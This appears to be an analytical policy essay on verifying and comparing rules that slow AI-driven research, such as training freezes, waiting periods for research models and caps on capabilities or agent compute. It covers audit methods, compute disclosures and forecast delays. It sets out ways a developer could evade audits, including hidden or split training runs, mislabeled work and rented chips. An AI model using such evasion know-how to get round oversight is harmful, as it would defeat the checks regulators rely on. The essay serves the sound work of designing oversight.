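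Physical signs help most when a run is long. A run of 10^26 FLOP occupies 100,000 chips for about a month, so an inspector who visits every two weeks would see it. The same chips finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in seven hours. At a large developer, a freeze with a low threshold therefore depends on continuous records, and inspectors visit mainly to check that the records are accurate.

### Research agents among the customers

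A developer's research agent and a customer's coding agent both read code, change it and run tests for hours, possibly on the same server. To tell them apart, an auditor needs to know who sent each request and what they did with the answer, which an electricity meter or a map of the network cannot show.

The account that sent a request usually shows whether it came from inside the company. Finding out what the request was for takes more work, because someone has to read the transcript or follow the resulting code. Lifland and colleagues think auditors could learn, after some trial and error, to judge whether a model's activity counts as AI research. They would prefer to make exceptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop these exceptions if they made the rule too complex or too easy to game.

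A waiting period is simpler to check in one respect, because auditors can compare the weights on an internal server with the hashes the developer has filed. But Lifland points out that auditors must also separate internal from external work and account for all of the company's compute. They can easily check a model's age only on servers they know about.

### Where training looks like inference

Reinforcement learning makes a training run harder to recognize from its hardware, because the model's attempts at practice problems are inference. Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating it. If the developer trains on one attempt in ten, generation accounts for about 77% of the run's arithmetic (10 units out of 13, counting the generation of one attempt as one unit). These attempts can run on loosely connected servers, as inference for customers does. An inspector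 who looked only for large groups of tightly linked chips would miss most of the run.

The run still produces new weights, which are some evidence that it took place. But to count its FLOP, the inspector needs a record of which inference produced training material, and an electricity meter can't provide that.

A developer could hide a large training run by splitting it across several sites, none with enough chips to attract attention. The sites would still have to exchange information about the weights, and an inspector would have to show that they were part of the same run. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* proposes challenge inspections, in which the United States or China could demand access to a site at random or on suspicion. Evidence from one site might then expose the whole network. MIRI considers it highly unlikely that such an operation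 could stay secret if inspectors combined these inspections with other methods, but both governments would first have to grant the inspection rights. To check a domestic freeze, a regulator could start by comparing the companies' own records from different sites.

### From the log to the disclosure

A proposal called verified compute allocation disclosures would create such records. Companies would regularly publish how they use their compute, and an outside auditor would check the figures. Dean and Larsen describe how it could work.

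The company first logs every workload in a database. Each entry gives the chip-hours, the type of chip and the time. Entries for research jobs also give the owner, the code and the datasets. Entries for inference give the account, the model, the number of tokens and the transcript, unless a customer's contract forbids the company to keep it. Another field shows whether the output feeds into training, which an auditor needs to know to check reinforcement learning.

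A research job's entry also identifies the agent that started it, and an agent's entry lists the research jobs it launched. Suppose an agent uses 50 chip-hours of inference and starts an experiment that takes 2,000. These links let the auditor count the agent's own 50 or the full 2,050, so a law could specify either total.

Next, the company converts its chips into H100-equivalents. An error in a conversion ratio affects the whole disclosure. Suppose a company has 50,000 H100s and 20,000 newer chips. If each newer chip counts as 2.5 H100s, the total is 100,000 H100-equivalents. The company uses 6,000 of the newer chips for capabilities research, which is 15,000 H100-equivalents, or 15% of the total. If it counted each newer chip as only 2 H100s, it would report 12,000 out of 90,000, or 13.3%. Once the ratios are public, outsiders with the same chips can test them.

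The company then classifies each workload by purpose, using AI models for some of the sorting and people for the rest. The figures therefore depend on the disputed distinction between capabilities and safety work. Reasonable people can disagree about a job's purpose even when a training log records exactly how long it ran.

The estimate of idle compute covers the chip-hours missing from the company's log. Without it, nobody could tell an idle chip from one whose work the company had failed to log. A company with 100,000 chips has 33.6 million chip-hours in two weeks. If its log accounts for 31.2 million, the other 2.4 million, or 7%, should belong to chips that were off or waiting for work. An auditor can check this against the electricity records, since an unused chip draws much less power than a busy one.

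The company publishes the result in a disclosure that explains the method, estimates the error and lists any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. The disclosure also describes about 30 projects that the company classified as non-capabilities work, chosen at random with probability proportional to the compute they used.

This sample would probably include some mislabeled capabilities research even if there were little of it. In Dean and Larsen's example of a company under a cap, non-capabilities R&D takes 11% of all compute. If projects worth one percentage point of the company's compute were actually capabilities research, they would make up about 9% of that category. The chance that 30 random draws include at least one of them is 1 − (10/11)^30, or 94%. For half a percentage point, the chance is 75%. But a misleading description could fool an auditor who read nothing else, so the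 auditor has to examine the sampled projects themselves.

Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish the figures through a channel that carries penalties for false reporting. A company could start by publishing them in the safety framework that SB 53 requires, then move them to its financial disclosures or report them under a regulation with strong penalties. They expect executives and directors who face such penalties to check the figures more carefully. That would help against a group of employees who hide work from the leadership, but would help less if the leadership wants to deceive.

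Finally, the outside auditor verifies the disclosure. According to Lifland, the auditor has to confirm that the company uses its visible compute as it reports, and that it has no other compute out of view.

### What an error of 6% could hide

Dean and Larsen think the basic version is too weak to verify a slowdown, because a real limit would put companies under heavy pressure to cheat. They estimate that further auditing measures could keep the error to about 6% even under that pressure, but they say that they published quickly and are not very confident in any detail.

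The 6% makes most sense as a share of all the company's compute, because the disclosure divides up the whole fleet and any compute that is missing from the log or in the wrong category is measured against that total. If it were 6% of the reported amount, the error on a 2% cap would be only 0.12% of the fleet. The auditor would then have to notice 120 misused chips among 100,000, which is implausible if the company is determined to hide them.

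The consequences depend heavily on the size of the cap. The table assumes that a company has 100,000 chips and puts all the missed compute to the restricted use.

| | 15% cap on capabilities R&D | 2% cap on agents |
|---|---|---|
| Chips the cap allows | 15,000 | 2,000 |
| Chips in use if the audit misses 6% of the fleet | 21,000 | 8,000 |
| Amount over the limit | 40% | 300% |
| Highest reported share that guarantees compliance | 9% | None |

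A regulator could account for the error on the broad cap by setting the reported limit at 9%, so that the true figure would be at most 15%. An honest company would then lose six points of research compute that the law meant to allow. The regulator could not do the same for the 2% cap, because a company that reported zero could still be using 6%.

The result for agents is worse than a fourfold excess suggests. At the share that Anthropic estimated for July, agents in Dean and Larsen's example company use only about 8,000 chips before any cap. The company could report full compliance with a 2% cap and keep all its agents running.

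This is the worst case, and auditors have other evidence. If agents lost three quarters of their compute, they should write much less of the company's code and start fewer experiments. The researchers who work with them every day would also know whether the cap had changed anything. These checks might expose a company that ignored the limit altogether, but would rarely show whether its agents used 2% of compute or 4%. A complete ban on research agents is easier to enforce than a very small allowance, because auditors would only have to prove that the company used agents, not measure how much compute they used.

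### Where the error comes from

A company may leave some compute out of the log, use another company's compute, or record compute under the wrong purpose. Dean and Larsen are especially worried about the last two, because a company can gradually start doing either without telling an outright lie. They would require the company to state explicitly in each disclosure that it is doing neither.

Much of the world's AI compute is outside the frontier AI companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably used less than half. An audit of these companies' own data centres would leave out most of the places where a developer could rent chips.

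Renting chips leaves a financial record. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, 6,000 chips cost about $105 million a year. Auditors should therefore see a company's contracts and payments as well as its servers, and cloud providers should report large customers. These measures would not cover work that another firm does with its own chips and passes on as data or advice.

If the cap is a percentage of a company's total compute, even honest companies may disagree about what the total includes. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Anthropic's or OpenAI's models for their own customers and share the revenue. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* calls it ambiguous whether this compute belongs to the developer. If a company has 100,000 chips and its partners use another 25,000 to serve its models, a 15% cap allows 15,000 chips for research if the partners' chips are excluded and 18,750 if they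 are included. A fixed limit in chip-hours avoids this dispute, though it still needs a complete count of the restricted work.

Westover and Sheffield recommend that companies count doubtful work as capabilities research. This makes classification errors less harmful, because honest mistakes then tend to make the reported share too high. It doesn't address compute that the company leaves out of the log.

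### Whether a training freeze needs the disclosures

Lifland argues that nearly every restriction short of switching off the chips, including a requirement to get approval before training runs, needs verified disclosures. A company could follow the rule on the compute that auditors see and break it elsewhere. If that is right, a training freeze loses much of its apparent advantage in simplicity over limiting agents' compute.

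The argument is strong for hidden compute. If an audit missed 6,000 chips, and they sat together with fast links, they could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in five days and one of 10^25 FLOP in 48 days. A run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in Californian law, would take about 16 months. Missing those chips could therefore defeat a freeze with a low threshold within a week, but would hardly matter for a short freeze at the Californian threshold.

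Misclassified work is less of a problem for a training freeze than for a cap on capabilities compute. If the missing 6% consists of thousands of small research jobs under the wrong label, all of it escapes the cap. Those jobs wouldn't break a training freeze unless they all contributed to the same model, because none of them is a large training run.

Auditors can check a full halt on training without sorting work by purpose. *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) describes checks that monitored chips only run inference on permitted models. An inspector could choose some recorded answers at random and run the same inputs through a trusted copy of the weights. If the results match, the chips probably did the recorded work. An agent's work on designing the next model would pass this check, as would an answer to a customer's request for a recipe. Lui adds that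 inspectors still need ways to detect undeclared computation.

*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes the AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare its compute, and all new training would pause, probably verified by checks that chips are running only inference. This requires a complete inventory of chips, but nobody would have to judge whether each job serves safety or capabilities.

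Inference-only checks enforce a stricter rule than a training freeze with a threshold. They would also stop the small training runs that make up many experiments, including the five-minute runs in Karpathy's autoresearch. Lui contrasts them with training verification, which would check, for example, that no run exceeds a set number of FLOP. Training verification is technically harder but lets some training continue. Lui warns against putting nearly all effort into the inference-only approach.

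A regulator could make this easier by confining experiments to small, separate groups of chips. A group of 100 chips would need 289 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. The company's other chips could then run under checks that they were used only for inference. The company could no longer run its larger experiments, and inspectors would have to make sure that the groups did not work on a shared model.

Lifland is therefore right that a training freeze needs a verified inventory, and a freeze with a threshold also needs a log of training work. A freeze does not need the full classification by purpose, which is the most disputed part of the disclosures. Lifland would want the disclosures even if a freeze did not need them, because a regulator could not otherwise check that research itself has slowed.

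### Rules for allies and rivals

The United States could check its own companies without new technology. Lifland and colleagues suggest a temporary pause in which companies must use all their compute to serve outside customers. This would stop both training and internal research agents, so auditors would not have to separate permitted from forbidden research. Lifland and colleagues think interviews with employees and protection for whistleblowers might be enough to verify the pause if penalties were harsh, but they would still prefer auditors with access like that of a privileged employee.

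Even this rule has gaps. A company could generate data before the pause and use it afterwards, and its human researchers could keep improving inference. It could also collect training material through its customers. Lifland and colleagues propose that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customer data.

Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators, who would follow its measurements of compute allocation, among other things. But their access does not guarantee that the public can judge the result, as the heavy redactions in METR's assessment showed. A law should at least forbid companies to redact the compute totals, the error estimate and the auditor's unresolved objections.

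Published totals would be much weaker evidence between rival states. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that a model's total training FLOP, or the split between training and inference, cannot rule out secret development. It calls for evidence about individual workloads that nobody can later replace without being noticed, along with measures against hidden work. This is a good reason, even for a domestic rule, to treat the detailed log as the main evidence and the public disclosure as a summary of it.

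The tools countries would need to check each other's freezes are not ready. Some would use devices in or beside the chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* puts the necessary monitoring technology one to two years away. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. The data centres could reopen once better tools were available.

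Plan A aims to place at least 98.5% of China's chips at sites that American auditors can inspect. This is a target for the inventory, so it measures something different from the 6% error in a company's allocation. If a country had a million chips of the 2023 type, the remaining 1.5% would be 15,000 chips, which together could train a model with 10^25 FLOP in 19 days. If the threshold were 10^25 FLOP, a nearly complete inventory would therefore still need other safeguards.

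The following table compares what auditors would need in order to check each rule. The errors are for a company with 100,000 chips whose audit misses up to 6% of them.

| Rule | Main signal | Record to check | Auditor access | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training freeze at 10^26 FLOP | Many linked chips busy for weeks; new weights | Chip inventory, training logs, FLOP total for each model | Site visits, power and network data, training logs | About 25% on a run's size from outside, less with logs; missed chips need 16 months for a forbidden run |
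| Training freeze at 10^24 FLOP | May last only hours on a large fleet | The same, kept continuously | Continuous access to logs, with surprise visits | Missed chips need only five days for a forbidden run |
| Training freeze that counts reinforcement learning | Inference that feeds into new weights | Links between model attempts and training | Training code and inference logs | Larger than for pretraining, because attempts resemble ordinary inference |
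| 15% cap on capabilities R&D | No single physical sign | All workloads, classified by purpose | Employee-like access to code, projects and contracts | Up to 6 percentage points, or 40% over the cap |
| 2% cap on research agents | None that separates agents from customers | Accounts, transcripts and the jobs agents start | The same, plus transcripts | Up to 6 percentage points, or four times the permitted compute |
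| Waiting period for research models | Recent weights on internal servers | Filing dates, hashes and internal requests | Internal servers and some customer traffic | Up to 6,000 chips could run a barred model |
| All compute for outside customers | Any training or internal use | Customer accounts and chip inventory | Staff interviews and spot checks, ideally employee-like access | Up to 6,000 missed chips, but few disputes over purpose |

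## Estimating the delay each freeze buys

A company can fully obey a rule and still reach dangerous capabilities almost as soon as it would have without the rule. Most published estimates of the delay come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the proposals of Lifland and of Dean and Larsen. The group uses a program called the AI Futures Model to simulate a leading AI company and forecast when AI will fully automate AI research and when it will automate nearly all white-collar work. The takeoff is the period of rapid progress in which AI passes these milestones on its way to superintelligence.

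| Rule | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | 2 to 3 days (for "dangerous capabilities" in general) | |
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout the takeoff | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period from January 2027 | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 15% cap on capabilities R&D compute from January 2027 | About a year (for the "intelligence explosion") | |

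Lifland gives the first three estimates as medians and stresses that the distribution for the longer waiting period is wide. Dean and Larsen call the fourth a rough estimate. The table compares a single training delay at one company with rules that stay in force for the whole takeoff, so the more than hundredfold difference between the estimates for a training delay and a cap is not a like-for-like comparison.

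### How the model turns a rule into a delay

At each point in time, the simulation calculates how many experiments the company can run, given its human and AI coders and its experiment compute. It multiplies this number by research taste, a measure of how well researchers choose what to try, to get research effort. Research effort raises software efficiency, the capability the company gets from each FLOP of training, but each gain takes more effort than the last. Better software and more chips produce a better AI model, which does more of the coding and has better taste, and this raises research effort again.

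In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) changed their forecasting model to explicitly simulate the leading AI model's training run, so a discovery doesn't improve the company's AI models until a run applies it. This made very fast takeoffs less likely. It also matters for judging freezes, because delaying training can slow simulated progress only if the simulation includes training as a step.

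A rule weakens one or more links in the loop, and the delay is the difference between the dates with and without the rule. A pretraining delay holds up the step from software to a better model, while a waiting period holds up the step from a better model to better research. The broad cap reduces compute for training, experiments and agents.

The estimate for Anthropic's six-week delay is so low because all other work continues. Dean and Larsen point out that a rule can slow AI development only by reducing an input or making the company use its inputs less efficiently, and the delay does little of either. Losing two and a half days out of 42 is equivalent to research running about 6% slower for six weeks.

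Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay, but METR's pilot study suggests the true delay could be a few times larger. The step from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5 might have sped up algorithmic progress by 38%. If the missing successor would have done the same, and algorithms account for two thirds of progress, the company would have moved 25% faster with it. Six weeks without it would then delay the company by about eight and a half days. This estimate is probably too high for Anthropic, which already has an unreleased November model and can keep improving it through post-training.

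A fairer comparison would have the company hold back pretraining for six weeks in each of six generations. If each hold caused the same delay, the total would be 12 to 18 days. The 14-day waiting period would still cause more delay, but about twice as much instead of eleven times.

### Why a waiting period costs about twice its length

It may seem odd that a 14-day wait puts off white-collar automation by four weeks. The reason is that the company loses time repeatedly. Let x be the research power of the newest trained model and L the length of the wait. The agents at work are only as good as the newest model was L days ago, so

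growth of x at time t = k × x(t − L)

where k is a constant. Suppose that x would rise eightfold in a year without any wait. The table shows how much longer the same rise takes with one.

| Waiting period | Extra time in this equation | Lifland's forecast for white-collar automation |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 28 days | 4 weeks |
| 60 days | 3.7 months | 3.5 months |
| 90 days | 5.3 months | 5 months |

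An eightfold rise is the value that fits the forecasts, so the match is not independent evidence for them. But the equation shows where the delay comes from. For short waits, the extra time is roughly L × ln(M), where M is the total rise in research power. The company therefore loses about one waiting period each time research power grows by a factor of 2.7. The forecast delay to the automation of AI research is about one waiting period, which corresponds to a 2.7-fold rise. The later milestone comes after an eightfold rise, so its delay is about ln(8), or 2.1, waiting periods.

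By the same equation, it would take a wait of roughly seven months to gain a year, and the nine months that Lifland and colleagues suggested in August would gain about 15 months. Using the simulation itself, Gould and Bostock find that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. Amodei's proposal would therefore fall short of the extra year or two that he argued in September could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock's figures are somewhat higher than Lifland's, as expected for a later milestone, but they do not test the model because they are based on it too.

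In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) used simple arithmetic instead. If six more generations separate today's models from one that Anthropic can no longer stop, and all progress halts for 14 days for each generation, the company gains 84 days. Lifland's figure for the same rule is a third of that, because research continues during the wait. Häggström thinks that six generations may be a gross overestimate and that even 84 days would be hopelessly inadequate.

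Lifland's figures for the 60- to 90-day period are also generous, because they assume the wait applies to every small improvement in a model, which Amodei's version does not require.

### Why a cap depends more on the length of the takeoff

A company that cuts its capabilities compute from 64% of the total to 15% keeps about 23% of that compute. If research labour stayed the same, algorithmic progress would continue at 0.23^0.45, or 0.52, of its old pace under Greenblatt's formula. If smaller training runs slowed the rest of progress by as much, a year's worth of progress would take 1.9 years. The delay of 11 months is close to Dean and Larsen's estimate. This calculation leaves out the agents that the company would have to switch off, which would lengthen the delay, and the growth of its fleet under a percentage cap, which would shorten it.

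The cap lengthens a takeoff in proportion to its original length, while the waiting period adds a nearly fixed number of days. The next table shows both calculations for takeoffs of different lengths, again assuming an eightfold rise in research power.

| Length of the takeoff at full speed | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 15% cap |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.5 months | 5.5 months |
| 12 months | 3.7 months | 11 months |
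| 24 months | 3.8 months | 22 months |

The cap therefore buys much more delay than the 60-day wait only if takeoff lasts a year or more. In a six-month takeoff the two delays are much closer, even though the cap removes three quarters of the company's research compute. Lifland and colleagues similarly argue that limits on the age of models matter more when takeoff is fast. In the table, the 60-day wait lengthens a six-month takeoff by more than half but a two-year takeoff by only a sixth.

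According to Lifland and colleagues, a constant percentage cap causes most of its delay at fairly low levels of capability, while a limit on the age of research models allows faster progress early on and slows it more later. They prefer the delay to come later, when the danger is greater and stronger models can help with safety research and government. An estimate of the delay to a single milestone doesn't show when that delay occurs.

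Nobody knows how long the takeoff will be. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) modifies the AI Futures Model by dividing research taste into two skills. The first is judging whether a result from a small experiment will hold at large scale, which AI can learn from feedback. The second is judging whether the experiment measures anything that matters, which is much harder to supervise. In the AI Futures Model, taste improves by three standard deviations (of the spread among human researchers) for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. When ronbodkin lets the second skill improve by only half a standard deviation, the automation of white-collar work moves from June 2027 to February 2029, a shift of 20 months, which is longer than any delay in the published forecasts.

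The AI Futures Project has doubts about its model too. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's findings imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecast had put the chance of that happening by then below 4%. They looked for the error but reached no firm conclusion. When they kept only the simulated futures that match the new figure, the median date for automating AI research became February 2027. On that estimate, a rule that starts in January would have about a month to work before the first milestone.

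Some of these errors cancel, because each forecast compares two runs of the same simulation. If both runs reach a milestone half a year too late, the difference between them may still be right. An error in the strength of the loop does not cancel, because that strength determines how much a weaker agent or a smaller experiment slows the company down. The forecasts are therefore better evidence for how the rules rank than for how many days of delay each one causes.

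### Estimates from other groups

No other group has published forecasts for the same four rules, but some independent models are relevant. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) studies the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. In its model, progress depends on training compute and algorithms, and algorithms improve through experiments that use compute. If the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of task length halves too. A task length that AI would have reached in 18 months would then take 36 months.

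A percentage cap, by contrast, cuts compute once and then lets it grow as before. By the same reasoning, progress would gradually settle back into its old trend, delayed by the time it takes the company's fleet to grow enough to replace the lost compute. A fall from 64% to 15% is a little over two halvings, so if the fleet doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, the delay approaches 12 or 13 months. This agrees with Dean and Larsen's one-year figure, but partly by luck, since a fleet that doubled once a year would give about 25 months. The model also rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI keeps accelerating its own progress without more chips, so it omits much of the loop that a pause on AI-driven research is supposed to slow.

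In Gan's simulation, halving the share of a growing fleet devoted to capabilities delays the end of an 18-month takeoff by 4.1 months. This result is also consistent with a longer delay from the much deeper cut to 15%.

The delay a waiting period buys is very uncertain. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that once AI can automate AI research, software progress will initially be 2 to 32 times as fast as it was from 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8. It also gives a probability of about 60% that progress will then accelerate further. If research power rose by those factors after a waiting period began, the short-wait formula would put the delay from a 60-day wait at between 40 and 210 days. The range would be wider if progress kept accelerating.

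### Two rules without a forecast

None of the estimates covers an indefinite training freeze or a cap on research agents alone. The figures below are illustrations, not forecasts, of how a constant change of pace would shift the date of a milestone that is 12 months away at full speed.

For a freeze that stops new pretraining but allows post-training, the best available guide is Ivanov's result for open models, where scores at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast as they did overall. At that pace the milestone would take 23 months, a delay of 11 months, about the same as under the 15% cap. But if post-training stops producing gains before the milestone is reached, the milestone won't arrive until the freeze ends. The delay could be short if today's base models are already good enough to reach it, as Larsen and colleagues find plausible. A freeze that also stops post-training would delay the milestone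 for nearly as long as it lasts, because progress could come only from better harnesses and cheaper inference.

If a cap on agent compute halves research labour and the freed chips go to experiments, algorithmic progress slows to 73% of its uncapped pace under Greenblatt's formula. The cap doesn't affect larger training runs. If those account for a third of progress, the overall pace is 82% of what it would be without the cap, and the milestone arrives 2.6 months late. The delay is only about a month if labour and compute are poor substitutes and agents have already made labour plentiful. Tadepalli credits extra chips with much of Anthropic's acceleration and concludes that regulation should restrict R&D compute.

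Unlike the cap, a complete ban on research agents removes the loop. If agents would have made progress over the coming year three times as fast as people alone could, people alone would need three years to reach the milestone. That two-year delay is far longer than the one the cap gives. The more someone expects agents to contribute, the longer the estimated delay, so people who expect a fast takeoff should also expect the longest delay from a ban.

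### What each rule leaves in store

These delays are measured while the rule is in force, so they don't subtract the time a company can recover by moving faster once the rule ends. Larsen and colleagues note that almost every proposal for slowing AI leaves some overhang, meaning built-up capacity for faster progress later. The rule affects both what a company builds up while it waits and how much of the lost time it can recover.

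Discoveries accumulate unused for as long as a training freeze lasts. The company has a strong incentive to keep collecting them, because its next training run can turn a year of discoveries into one large jump in capability. If the discoveries leak, a rival can make that jump itself.

When a compute cap ends, the company can move chips from customers back to research within days. This restores its pace of research, but the company still lacks the findings from experiments it didn't run under the cap. Training compute is an exception, because one large run can recover at once what the company lost by keeping its runs small.

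During a waiting period, the company has a stronger model that it has already trained and may already be selling, but that its research agents can't use yet. They can switch to it on the day the rule ends. This backlog never exceeds one waiting period's worth of progress, so it is the smallest of the three when the wait is short. Here too, ending the rule speeds up future research, but the company still lacks the findings that better agents would have made earlier.

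### Gross and net delay

In a simple example, a company makes one month of progress per month, two thirds of it from better methods and one third from larger training runs. A regulator freezes its successor training for a year. If we ignore acceleration and any gains from post-training, the company's best model ends the year 12 months behind where it would have been (the gross delay).

Research continued during that year at, say, 80% of its usual pace, because the agents doing it didn't improve. The company has therefore accumulated methods that provide 6.4 months of progress (12 × 2/3 × 0.8). Its fleet has also grown as planned, so its first new run can be as large as it would have been without a freeze, which adds another 4 months. If everything works the first time, that run recovers 10.4 months, and the net delay is only 1.6 months.

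A company probably won't be able to use all its stored progress as soon as a freeze ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* expects an outcome somewhere between two extremes, one where the company catches up fully after a pause and one where it resumes at its old rate and stays behind by the whole length of the pause. One reason is that companies learn from each run, so a run of 10^28 FLOP goes better if the company did one of 10^27 a year before. Progress also brings in revenue, investment, skilled staff and useful data, and a frozen company gets less of each. If only half of the stored progress is usable at first, the net delay in the example rises to 6.8 months.

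For comparison, a cap that halves the pace of all progress for a year causes a gross delay of 6 months. A third of that comes from smaller training runs, and the company can quickly recover that third afterwards, so the net delay is 4 months.

| Rule, in force for 12 months | Gross delay | Recovered soon after | Net delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training freeze, all stored progress usable | 12 months | 10.4 months | 1.6 months |
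| Training freeze, half of it usable | 12 months | 5.2 months | 6.8 months |
| Training freeze with a limit on pretraining research | 12 months | 5.6 months | 6.4 months |
| Compute cap that halves the pace | 6 months | 2 months | 4 months |

In this example, the training freeze has twice the gross delay of the cap but could have less than half the net delay. Which gains more time depends on how well methods tested only in small experiments work together in a large run. The freeze gains less time if small experiments are informative, because the company can do good research throughout and catch up quickly afterwards. If they are not, the company accumulates fewer useful methods during the freeze and has more trouble using them later.

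### Limiting pretraining research as well

The third row shows the effect of reducing the store of unused methods directly. Larsen and colleagues propose extending Pachocki's perplexity limits so that companies restrict their research on pretraining methods as well as their largest runs. They would favour the limits much more if companies also stopped unused methods from building up. The row assumes the added limit removes three quarters of the stored methods, which leaves 1.6 months from methods and 4 months from the larger fleet. If companies can use all of this, the net delay rises from 1.6 months to 6.4.

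Adding a limit on pretraining research improves a training freeze but makes it harder to enforce. Pretraining experiments can be small, so a regulator could not recognise them by size and would have to judge what each job is for. Many findings also serve more than one purpose. A better data filter may help post-training, and faster code for the chips makes both training and inference cheaper. A plain training freeze avoids these judgments. With the limit added, the freeze requires a log of experiments sorted by purpose, and in practice it becomes a cap on one part of capabilities R&D.

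The limit would also have to cover human researchers, at least in part. They can work out a new architecture on paper and test it when the freeze ends. The regulator can't prevent this, but an untested idea is worth much less than one that has held up in a hundred experiments. Limiting experiment compute for pretraining would therefore get most of the benefit without policing what researchers think about.

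### When an overhang makes a freeze harmful

A freeze can do harm even if its net delay is positive, because it replaces time with stronger models with time with today's. In the example with full catch-up, the freeze adds 12 months with today's models but removes 10.4 months with gradually stronger ones, because the company skips those levels in a single run. If a month with today's models is worth 1 and a month with the stronger ones is worth w, the freeze is worth having only if 12 is more than 10.4 × w, so w must be below 1.15. This threshold is 2.3 if only half the stored progress is usable, and 2.1 with the limit on pretraining research.

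There are good reasons to think w is well above 1 for some work. AI Impacts argues that time is most valuable for safety near the end, when researchers can study more powerful models and have a clearer idea of what dangerous ones will look like. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* adds that nobody can predict when the critical period will come, and that a pause that ends before then may add no time to that period, or even shorten it. It argues that brakes a regulator can adjust, such as a cap that rises at a variable rate, are better. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, likewise considers it a blunder to halt progress and resume it later in a worse position.

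Larsen and colleagues reply that an overhang does net harm only if the faster progress later outweighs the serial time gained first. Serial time is calendar time for work whose steps must be done in order. A legislature needs months to pass a law even if its staff have better AI, and two governments need time to negotiate a treaty and set up ways to verify it. For this kind of work, an early month can be worth as much as a late one, or more if the result has to be ready before the takeoff. Alignment research on the strongest models gains less from an early month. A freeze early in the takeoff is therefore easier to defend if a government has a specific use for the time.

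Gan's simulation gives a separate reason to doubt that delay is the best use of a restriction. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the chance to 51% without delaying any capability. The best rule tested that also cuts capability research lowers it by less than one additional percentage point. But the comparison assumes a fixed limit on the services that customers may lose and a deadline for every capability, so it excludes the long delays that Lifland wants.

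A damaging jump requires both that the company can catch up and that the rule ends suddenly or fails to bind. AI Impacts lists several ways a limit on training could end suddenly. It might expire without renewal, a court might strike it down, or the government might repeal it in alarm at a rival country's progress. Repeal of this kind is a particular danger for a freeze in one country. Lifland and colleagues estimate that China would catch up in about a year if the United States halted, so the pressure to lift an American freeze would be greatest when a year of unused discoveries had built up.

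The jump need not happen if the freeze never ends or ends gradually. In the example, a regulator could raise the training limit step by step so that new models improve by one month's progress per month. The company would stay 12 months behind its old path for as long as the schedule held, and people would encounter each level of capability at the normal speed. But the company would still have 10.4 months of stored progress that it could use in a single training run, so the regulator would have to enforce the schedule as strictly as the freeze.

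## Choosing one freeze, the other or both

Nearly everyone who has proposed rules for AI-driven research wants to slow it down. They disagree about how much extra time the world needs, and their answers largely determine which rule they favour.

### A few months or many years

Amodei wants to slow AI development without stopping it. In Amodei's view, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and developers can build it safely (Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise). Amodei also objects to treating recursive self-improvement as all or nothing. Companies have used models for years to write data filters and speed up the arithmetic on their chips, which Amodei considers unremarkable. The dangerous extreme is a model that builds its successor without any human involvement or understanding. A pause would forbid both, whereas a waiting period would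 slow recursive self-improvement and still allow the ordinary uses.

This argument works only if safety methods are already close to good enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for a company racing to superintelligence.

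Lifland doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up the safety research. Getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. Lifland would therefore pause at once, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume, but no faster than it had to. MIRI also wants an international agreement, which would halt training above a low threshold and limit research.

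Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only safe choice is to stop the car. In September, Amodei seemed to be proposing to slow down to 50, but to Häggström, Anthropic's 14-day trial looks more like slowing to 85. Häggström also objects that Anthropic will not adopt the 60- to 90-day wait unless its rivals do, and argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance of delay unconditionally.

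The forecasts support Häggström on the size of the trial, since even a permanent 14-day wait gains only a few weeks. Lifland still values it as practice. A short freeze or a longer wait could be enough to gain a few months for better security and monitoring. If the world needs many years, a freeze of either kind in one country can't provide them, and the choice then depends on which one better protects the time needed to reach a treaty.

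### Limiting the compute or limiting the model

Lifland and Dean would ideally combine a compute cap with a limit on which models may do research. But they consider the two measures so close in value that if one were much easier to pass, they would push for that one. They were responding on the forum LessWrong to the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who would rather block the internal use of new models than move compute, mostly as part of a system based on risk assessments.

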